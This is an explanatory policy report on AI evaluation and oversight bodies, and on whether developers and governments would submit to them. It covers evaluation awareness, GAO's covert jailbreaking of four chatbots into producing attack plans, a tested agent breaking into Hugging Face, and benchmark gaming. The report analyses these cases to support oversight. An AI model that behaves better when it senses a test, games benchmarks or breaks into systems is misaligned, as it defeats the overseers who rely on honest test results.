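# Would an AI oversight body work, and would AI companies and governments submit to it?

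## What an evaluation body does and what it would mean for one to work

An evaluation body is a public or private organisation that tests AI systems or examines the companies that develop them, and reports what it finds. Several already exist. In 2026 heads of AI companies, legislators and governments proposed stronger ones, some national and some international, to check the most capable AI models for dangers such as skill at hacking, help with biological weapons, or a tendency to do things nobody asked for. Finance and aviation have long had outside checks, but the tests for AI are still immature. Both developers and outside evaluators concede in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the science cannot yet ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

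### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The paper includes companies that significantly extend someone else's model, for instance by training it further, but excludes companies that only build products on top of one. It defines the frontier by capability rather than by the money or computing power that went into a model, because capability is more directly linked to risk.

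An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards can stop it. To measure hacking ability, an evaluator might give the model a series of break-in exercises and count its successes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of tendency, where the evaluator asks of each input, "did the model do the right thing?" Anthropic says in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that it uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards should go with it. To test safeguards, people try to talk or trick the model past its refusals.

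An audit covers more than model tests. The auditor examines a developer's practices and claims, and might also interview staff, read training records, or find out who could copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are effectively the model). Brundage and colleagues want this wider view because a model can do harm even if no customer ever has access to it. Developers use some models only inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment, and a test of the public product would miss them.

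Inspection and licensing come from older industries, and both normally rest on law. An inspector has a right to enter without the owner's consent, and a licensing authority can forbid an activity until it gives permission. An evaluation body can exist without either power. People use the term "evaluation" loosely, though. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that there was no agreed terminology for evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues use the word broadly enough to cover the study of whole organisations. When a company announces that it has welcomed "independent evaluation", it may therefore be unclear which of these things it means.

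### Who tests frontier models now

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test models by arrangement with the developers. Some of these arrangements are commercial. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026). Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessors can complement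 company testing, for example by confirming that a developer's internal methods measure what they should.

Outside testing became a political demand in the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test broke into other people's systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, a system running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. By the end of September, six companies had signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported.

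### From a hazard to a remedy

Suppose that a new model has a dangerous ability which its developer has missed or played down. For an evaluation body to help by finding it, four things have to go right:

1. The body gains access to the model, and to whatever else it needs to see.
2. Its test detects the hazard.
3. The finding reaches the public, or the responsible authority, unaltered.
4. Someone with power over the model acts on it, by fixing, restricting, delaying or withdrawing it.

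In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes the tests. Access was easy because these products are on public sale, but GAO could not have tested an unreleased model this way. Investigators got past the safeguards of each product in under 12 hours and put together attack plans that GAO judged largely viable, though GAO accepted Anthropic's point that the trials were too few for statistical significance. GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, without the prompts that had worked. The companies sent written accounts of their efforts to strengthen safeguards, and a senator called for legislation. These responses may or may not close the gaps that the investigators used.

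For unreleased models, the first difficulty is getting enough access. Some evaluators told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days instead of weeks, often through a single connection shared with other testers that limits how much they can run. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such limits can make an evaluation less rigorous and its result less certain. The access a company formally offers may also be narrower than what it promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

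An evaluation body can miss dangers even when it has access to a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a capability test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a model that fails a dangerous task might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. To rule out misuse, evaluators would have to be better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also lead it to behave better than it otherwise would. One outside organisation that examined a Claude model concluded that, for this reason, it could learn little about the model's alignment (whether its aims matched its developer's intentions), a judgement quoted in the Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026).

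In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before a report is published, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is reasonable because attackers could exploit a weakness that is made public before it is fixed. But a delay also gives the company some control over when bad news appears, and Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

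*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines the last step by looking for public company responses to 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had credited to the evaluation. Companies may well fix problems without announcing it, so the remaining 14 per cent is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often they respond.

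### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Say that an evaluation body gains adequate access to 80 per cent of the models that carry a serious hazard. Given access, its tests detect the hazard half of the time. Given detection, an accurate report comes out in 80 per cent of cases, and given an accurate report, someone acts on it in 30 per cent. Then the chance that a hazard leads to action is

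0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.096,

or about 0.10. A body that looks respectable at each step would still lead to action on only one hazard in ten.

The multiplication assumes that each figure is conditional on success at the previous step. The 0.5 is the detection rate among models the body could examine properly. The rate among all hazardous models, including those the body never saw, is 0.4, and multiplying that by 0.8 would count the lack of access twice. Figures from one group of developers may also mislead about another. A company that opens its records willingly is probably more inclined to fix problems found in them, so the rate of action among willing companies will overstate the rate among the rest.

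The weakest step offers the most room for improvement. With everything else unchanged, perfect access would raise the product from 0.096 to 0.12, and perfect tests would double it to 0.19. If every accurate report led to action, it would rise to 0.32. Replacing the invented 30 per cent chance of action with the Belfer Center's 14 per cent lowers the product to about 0.045, or fewer than one hazard in twenty. These figures don't measure any real body, but they suggest some caution about proposals that increase access without making action on reports more likely.

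### Effectiveness, compliance and deterrence

An evaluation body's effectiveness is the amount by which it reduces risk. The number of tests it runs is a poor guide to this, and so is the one-in-ten figure alone, because some hazards matter far more than others, some fixes fail, and the developer might have found the problem without help. If the body prompts action on ten hazards out of a hundred (again, invented numbers) and the company's own staff would have caught four of those ten anyway, the body has contributed six. Tests can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed, and that harm should be subtracted from the reduction in risk.

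Compliance is conduct that matches a rule or commitment, whether or not the rule caused it. Compliance can be complete while effectiveness is close to zero. The White House pledge, for example, commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company that already employed one complied on the day it signed, without changing anything. Another could comply by hiring an evaluator and allowing it a few days with a model that recognises tests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warned of this sort of outcome in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, where she spoke of evaluations "ending up as a checkbox exercise". The remedies she listed included a duty to fix deficiencies.

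Even if only the most careful developers submit to tests, those tests may prevent accidents. But Brundage and colleagues warn that these companies then bear an expense their rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to the weakest developers.

So far the body has worked by finding faults that then get fixed. It may also work by deterrence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer that expects outsiders to look may invest in safeguards earlier. The outsiders would then find nothing because the faults had already been fixed. A year without adverse findings could therefore mean that developers fixed problems in advance, or that the tests were too weak to detect them. Telling the two apart would require evidence of what developers did before the evaluators arrived, or of how they behaved before the body existed.

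Deterrence depends on the same probabilities, though the calculation is somewhat different. Imagine a developer that cares only about cost, and for which forced action would mean a delay costing $100 million. If the chance of that delay is 0.096, the developer would pay up to $9.6 million for an early fix. Bad publicity requires only the first three steps, which have a combined probability of 0.32. A developer that fears a damning report might therefore change its conduct even if no authority ever acts on one. Real companies have other motives, including their staff's wish not to cause a disaster, so this example covers only one of several pressures.

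Companies that expect a test may also change their conduct in ways that make nobody safer. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95 per cent on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), companies may be training on it.

### Would it work, and would anyone obey it?

These two questions need separate answers, and the invented numbers can roughly separate them. If every developer gave full access, nobody altered the reports, and every accurate finding led to action, three of the four figures would become 1 and the product would be 0.5. The tests would still miss half of the hazards, and more legal power would not directly change that. The further fall from 0.5 to about 0.10 comes from refused access, altered reports and inaction, which better test science would not fix.

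The separation is not complete. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access to cope with evaluation awareness, including "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. If that is right, a developer that cooperates grudgingly lowers the detection rate as well as the access rate. A company can also obey a rule that requires too little or applies too late. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, argues that a capable model with the wrong aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Full compliance with a rule about public release would not prevent that harm.

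Both companies and governments have to comply. A developer that accepts an adverse finding may lose months of sales to a rival. A government may have to enforce such a finding against one of its own leading companies, and an international body might require it to let foreign inspectors into laboratories it regards as a national asset.

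## The bodies that have been proposed

Between June and mid-July 2026, the heads of three frontier developers each published a plan for outside oversight of the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded mostly by the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum led by the United States. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* described the plans as converging, because all three men want outsiders to examine the most capable models before release. The three disagree about who could overrule a company after a bad result, and how soon.

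By then, the US government was already intervening ad hoc. In June the Trump administration restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this as a de facto licensing scheme. Companies therefore had to compare any new body with this kind of intervention as well as with being left alone.

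### Amodei's federal agency

Amodei's essay came out on 10 June together with a detailed framework from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, qualified third parties would have to test a model in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate those risks. A government agency could then block the model, or pull it if it was already in use. Because third parties would do the testing, the agency could manage with fewer specialists of its own, but its decisions would depend on the quality of the testers' reports. Anthropic lists licensing evaluators among the functions that federal law might take over, which would give the government some say in who does the testing.

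The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the elementary calculations a computer performs). The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The computing threshold is low. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this threshold alone would cover models that are several years old. The financial thresholds narrow the scope more. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Anthropic wants the agency to review the criteria at least once a year,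 which could close such a gap, though perhaps only after a developer had used it.

Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties tied to their global annual revenue and rising with repeated violations. The link to revenue matters because a fixed fine can become a routine expense for a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales.

Axios reports that the agency would have the power to block products "from Day 1", but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* allows that policymakers could begin with a lighter-touch approach. Anthropic also asks for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overbroad use of the agency's discretion. The request isn't simply self-serving, because an agency that can stop a product worth billions could misuse that power, for instance to punish a company that had displeased the government. But each right of appeal also gives a developer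 another way to contest an adverse finding.

This plan would require more of the government than the other two. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

### Hassabis's standards body

A contributor to Lawfare proposed a self-regulator for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO". Hassabis made the idea well known with an essay on 14 July that set out his own version. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US brokers, is funded by them, and answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Although FINRA is private, firms that deal in securities with the American public generally have to belong, and it can fine or expel them.

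Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the US government to establish the equivalent for AI. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. Industry would supply most of the money, since the body would need to hire scarce specialists and buy computing power for large-scale tests. It would work as follows:

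1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reaches them counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer voluntarily shares such a model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body, with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
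4. Once the procedure has proved itself, a pass becomes a condition of deployment in the US market.

At first the body would consult the companies as it developed its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Hassabis adds that it could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough.

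"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over its model five days before launch and still comply with the wording. Evaluators already complain of getting days instead of weeks. Hassabis also doesn't specify whether the reviewers would see a model's weights, training records or internal versions. Marius Hobbhahn's point about harm before release also applies here.

Hassabis defines the frontier by benchmark scores, so his scheme would cover the start-up that escapes Anthropic's financial thresholds. It would apply regardless of a model's country of origin or whether anyone can download its weights. But regulators often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its deployment, as Belfield points out in defending computing power as the trigger. The amount of computation is a cruder guide to danger, but a developer knows it in advance. Companies might also prefer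 to score just below the line, though Hassabis expects them to want the prestige of being recognized as a "Frontier Lab". That seems plausible while review is voluntary, but less so once a failed test can keep a product off the market.

The move from voluntary to compulsory review is the weakest part of the plan. Hassabis writes that it "could quickly follow" once the assessments are shown to work, but he sets no date and doesn't say who would decide when that has happened. A private body can't block access to the US market by itself, so compulsory review would depend on federal authority.

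In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, all current or former specialists in public technology policy, accept the FINRA form as reasonable but argue that the details will decide whether it works. They point out that companies now grant access to their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. They would write funding and access, including access to models used only internally, into the same multi-year commitments so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. They would also spend industry money on shared testing equipment and not on writing standards.

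Nguyen and colleagues also raise a problem that FINRA has never had. An AI evaluation can produce information that is a national security asset, such as a working method for attacking critical software. A body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. They suggest deciding in advance on three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, they expect secrecy to expand case by case. The public might then learn that a model had failed but not why, or might not learn of the failure at all.

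### Altman's international forum

Altman set out his plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, after a Group of Seven (G7) summit in France at which AI executives and world leaders discussed common standards. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would establish standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules."

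Altman's proposed forum is modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. He also cites aviation safety rules and international financial standards. The forum's leverage would differ from the IAEA's. According to Axios, it would certify countries as well as companies, and those that refused its standards could lose access to frontier models and markets. This could be a strong incentive for a country without a frontier developer, but a much weaker one for a state that can build its own models. For US companies, the threat depends on whether the US government would carry it out.

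SiliconANGLE considers enforcement the least complete part of the plan. Inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see very little of what happens inside the data centres where developers train models. A country might adopt every standard on paper while one of its companies secretly trained a more dangerous model. In the same week, analysts at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, urged the G7 to accept the industry's offer only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

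OpenAI published a separate plan for the United States eight days before Anthropic's framework. The plan's evaluator couldn't block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Altman's international plan therefore isn't a proposal to give a domestic regulator the power that Amodei wants. The institute adds that most of what the US plan needs to work, including threshold definitions and assessors, doesn't exist yet, and that much of the job would fall to policymakers.

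The table sets the three designs side by side.

| | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who creates it** | The US federal government | The US government, in partnership with industry | Governments, under US leadership |
| **Who pays** | Presumably the public, for the agency itself | Mostly the industry | Press accounts name no source of money |
| **What access it gets** | Compulsory tests by qualified third parties | Models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first | Enough to analyse capabilities and risks; press accounts mention no right of inspection |
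| **What it can do after a bad result** | Block or withdraw the model | Nothing binding at first; later, refuse the pass needed for the US market | Withhold certification, and with it access to models and markets |
| **Whom it covers** | Developers above computing and financial thresholds | Any developer whose model reaches the benchmark thresholds | Participating countries and companies |

These designs could coexist. A national agency might use tests written by a standards body, and an international forum might certify the country that uses both. But if only the voluntary parts are built, companies will have agreed to be examined without agreeing to accept any outside decision about their products. Overseers would have better access and might detect more hazards, but they would be no more able to act on them.

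### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's plan has come closest to becoming an institution, though it has lost an important part along the way. In July he told Axios that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive" about his talks with the administration, and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Among his rivals, Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a regulator modelled on FINRA, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

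A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had met several times since July, according to *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that the leading laboratories would have to set up a safety standards body even without the US government's support. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

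Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays that they had wanted a federally supervised body, but lost that option because too few of Trump's officials backed a proposed executive order. The companies could still have waited for Congress, but chose to continue without federal oversight.

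The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable requirements, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a summary of The Information's reporting in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. According to the same summary, it is still under discussion, and possibly disputed, whether the authority would test models itself or only write standards. People familiar with the plan doubted that the Commerce Department's testing centre had the technical capacity and money to test the most advanced models. If they are right, a body that only wrote standards would not solve the shortage of capable testers.

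The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, about becoming chief executive. Both have government experience, but appointing one of them would not give the authority governmental power. As of late September 2026, the reports had not described any enforcement powers.

FINRA is a somewhat misleading model for such a body. A broker that leaves FINRA generally can't keep serving the public, and a federal regulator supervises FINRA itself, but a developer that left a purely voluntary authority could keep selling its models. The authority would still have some force if its members agreed by contract to accept penalties, or if large customers refused to buy from companies without a certificate, though neither arrangement has appeared in the reports. It would also be harder to coordinate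 a slowdown, because competitors who agreed to delay their products could face antitrust objections that government supervision might have eased.

Smaller developers have their own reason for distrust. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. A certification process that costs Google a negligible sum might prevent a small rival from launching. Hassabis's exemption for non-frontier models answers part of this objection, but it wouldn't help a company like Cohere that caught up with the frontier and had to meet standards its three largest competitors wrote.

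The authority's founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An aggregator's claim that it launched in early October is unconfirmed. On the available evidence, it is still a plan and not yet one of the bodies that test models.

### The bills before Congress

Only legislation could reliably restore what the authority lost. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check developers' safety work. A separate draft would let the Commerce Department halt models. Verification organisations could improve access and testing, but they need someone to act on what they find. The Commerce Department could act under the second proposal, though it would need trustworthy findings to justify halting a model.

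ARI's proposal is useful for judging both. ARI argues that government must have the final authority to set and enforce standards, with a defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model. It would start with government testers, because an independent private market for testing doesn't yet exist, and hand the work to approved private organisations only as that market matures. The lack of a market is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on outside verifiers from the start. If there are only a few verifiers, and they depend on a handful of developers for business, a licence won't make them independent. The counterargument is that government can't hire enough specialists either, and the doubts about the federal testing centre's capacity support it.

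Another dispute concerns whether federal law should displace state laws on frontier AI, which is known as pre-emption. California, New York and Illinois already have such laws, and a weak federal scheme that displaced them could leave the public less protected. Anthropic and ARI would allow pre-emption only in exchange for a strong federal regime, and then only for narrow functions such as testing for catastrophic risks. ARI adds that compliance with federal rules shouldn't shield a developer from liability under other laws.

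The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for legislation without making it likely. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, gives the Democrats 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster (a delaying tactic that can prevent a vote), so every Democrat and four Republicans would have to support it. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have pressed for action on AI, and he cites polling in which nearly 80 per cent of Republicans want safety rules even if they slow development.

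President Donald Trump is a larger obstacle. He opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Wiblin's figures, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour. Wiblin expects that a bill that could win that many Republicans would have to be too weak to be of much use. His pessimism deserves some weight because it runs against his own hopes for far stricter rules.

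Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Wiblin considers smaller measures more promising. Congress could put money for the federal testing centre into a spending bill that the president would find hard to veto, and it could question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests. Mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections may also have enough support in Congress to override a veto. These measures would strengthen the centre and give it better information, but a developer could still release a model that failed its tests.

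Wiblin guesses that Trump or a veto-proof majority would act only after an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in, and he urges people to draft good legislation beforehand. A law written in the weeks after a catastrophe might well include the power to block models, but whether it also provided for competent tests and fair procedures would depend on how much of that drafting had been done.

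### An international agency, in stages

On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports, and Altman told the United Nations Security Council the next day that the world needed national and international standards. Demand for oversight therefore extends well beyond the American companies. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by industry as the arbiter of international standards, and would reserve seats on it for those governments from the start. An inspectorate would also need staff, money and permission to enter, which a joint statement does not provide.

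Belfield proposes a gradual approach that begins with national rules. These would build on requirements that already existed in some form when he wrote in 2024. A company would first notify its government of a very large training run, then submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and might eventually need approval before starting. Governments would also tighten security requirements and audit large data centres. Finally, a regulator could use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a release. Unlike a review in the last month before launch, this process would let outsiders intervene before a dangerous model existed.

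An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems. Belfield gives it five phases:

1. Run the first frontier evaluations.
2. Develop the international network of government AI institutes.
3. Agree on safeguards through the series of AI summits.
4. Begin to monitor compliance with them.
5. Try out audits and inspections of data centres.

The first two phases build on what governments already do, and allies could make progress on them without a treaty. The fourth and fifth, however, would require a state to let outsiders check its own companies and to accept what they found. Success with the early phases is therefore only modest evidence that the later ones would happen, because a government gives up little by sharing test methods and might still refuse to open a data centre to foreign inspectors.

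To bring in reluctant states, Belfield proposes a separate agreement that would bar countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. Altman's proposal also uses access as leverage, and Robert Trager, a researcher on AI governance, has linked an international standards organisation to market access. Belfield's agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, so that membership offered more than inspections.

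The scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge, visible data centres full of scarce chips. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made them unnecessary. He also thinks that building these institutions may take years or decades, whereas Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, within "a few short years". If both are right, the decisive models will arrive while the agency is still in its early phases, and national bodies will have to deal with them.

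## The bodies and laws that exist, and the place left for a new one

A new evaluation body would operate alongside government testers in the UK and the US, a European Union regulator that can fine developers and take models off the EU market, and frontier AI laws in three American states. But the government testers mostly test models at developers' invitation, and the European regulator has not yet used its stronger powers.

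### Testing by consent

UK AISI tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, tries to get around their safeguards, and measures "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. It can publish its findings but can't make a company change anything. It therefore depends on goodwill, and a US request to withhold models from it has already exposed that weakness.

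Money is less of a problem for the UK's AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the British government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is harder to decide whether the institute should also have legal powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A right to demand models would protect the institute from refusals, but companies that now share information informally might start sending it through their lawyers.

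CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has about $10 million a year. The British increase alone is more than ten times that, although it may have to last several years. CAISSI can't compel developers either, but by May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with five. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree, and promised access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those two agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to testing in 2026, which left Meta as the last major developer without an agreement, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). CAISSI's staff now also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

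### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order meant to give the federal government an early look at models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), several agencies develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their software before attackers get a similar tool.

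The window opens before this limited release, so officials could see a model well over a month before the public does. But a developer can allow less time or skip the process. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and The Next Web reports that companies can decline without penalty. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

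The order is also narrow because the designation depends on cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that agencies have to do the new work with existing appropriations.

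Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), she proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work and so keep them from depending on developers' money, assess the models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would be a sensible check on the NSA's judgement, but it would do nothing about a developer that did not take part.

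The administration has been more forceful outside the order. In June it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The federal government can therefore stop a model in practice, but it has no settled procedure under which a company could see the evidence and contest it.

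### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, covers more than cyber capability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
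- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

None of this is legally binding. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, what the auditor does. Meta's signature is still a gain, given its earlier reluctance. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing, has not signed.

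CNA (2026) reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

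These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The order is odd, though, because the auditor arrives up to a month before the company must have the minimum standards that an audit would presumably test. Unless the companies finish their standards early, the auditors will either start without agreed standards or help write the ones they then apply.

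### What the states require

State law is binding, but so far it mostly requires companies to disclose information. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's proposed federal framework. Large developers of such models must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. They must also send state officials summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but they don't have to let an outsider examine the models.

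New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027. From then on they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Illinois is the only one of the three to make an outside examination compulsory. It will require independent audits from 2028, and developers have until then to persuade Congress to override the requirement.

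New York has also started the country's first state-run testing programme. More than 80 scientists will work through a centre at Binghamton University, with computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. But as Engadget points out, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the RAISE Act won't give it access to unreleased models. The programme could still catch exaggerated claims about models once they are on sale, as GAO's covert tests caught weak safeguards.

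### The EU's powers

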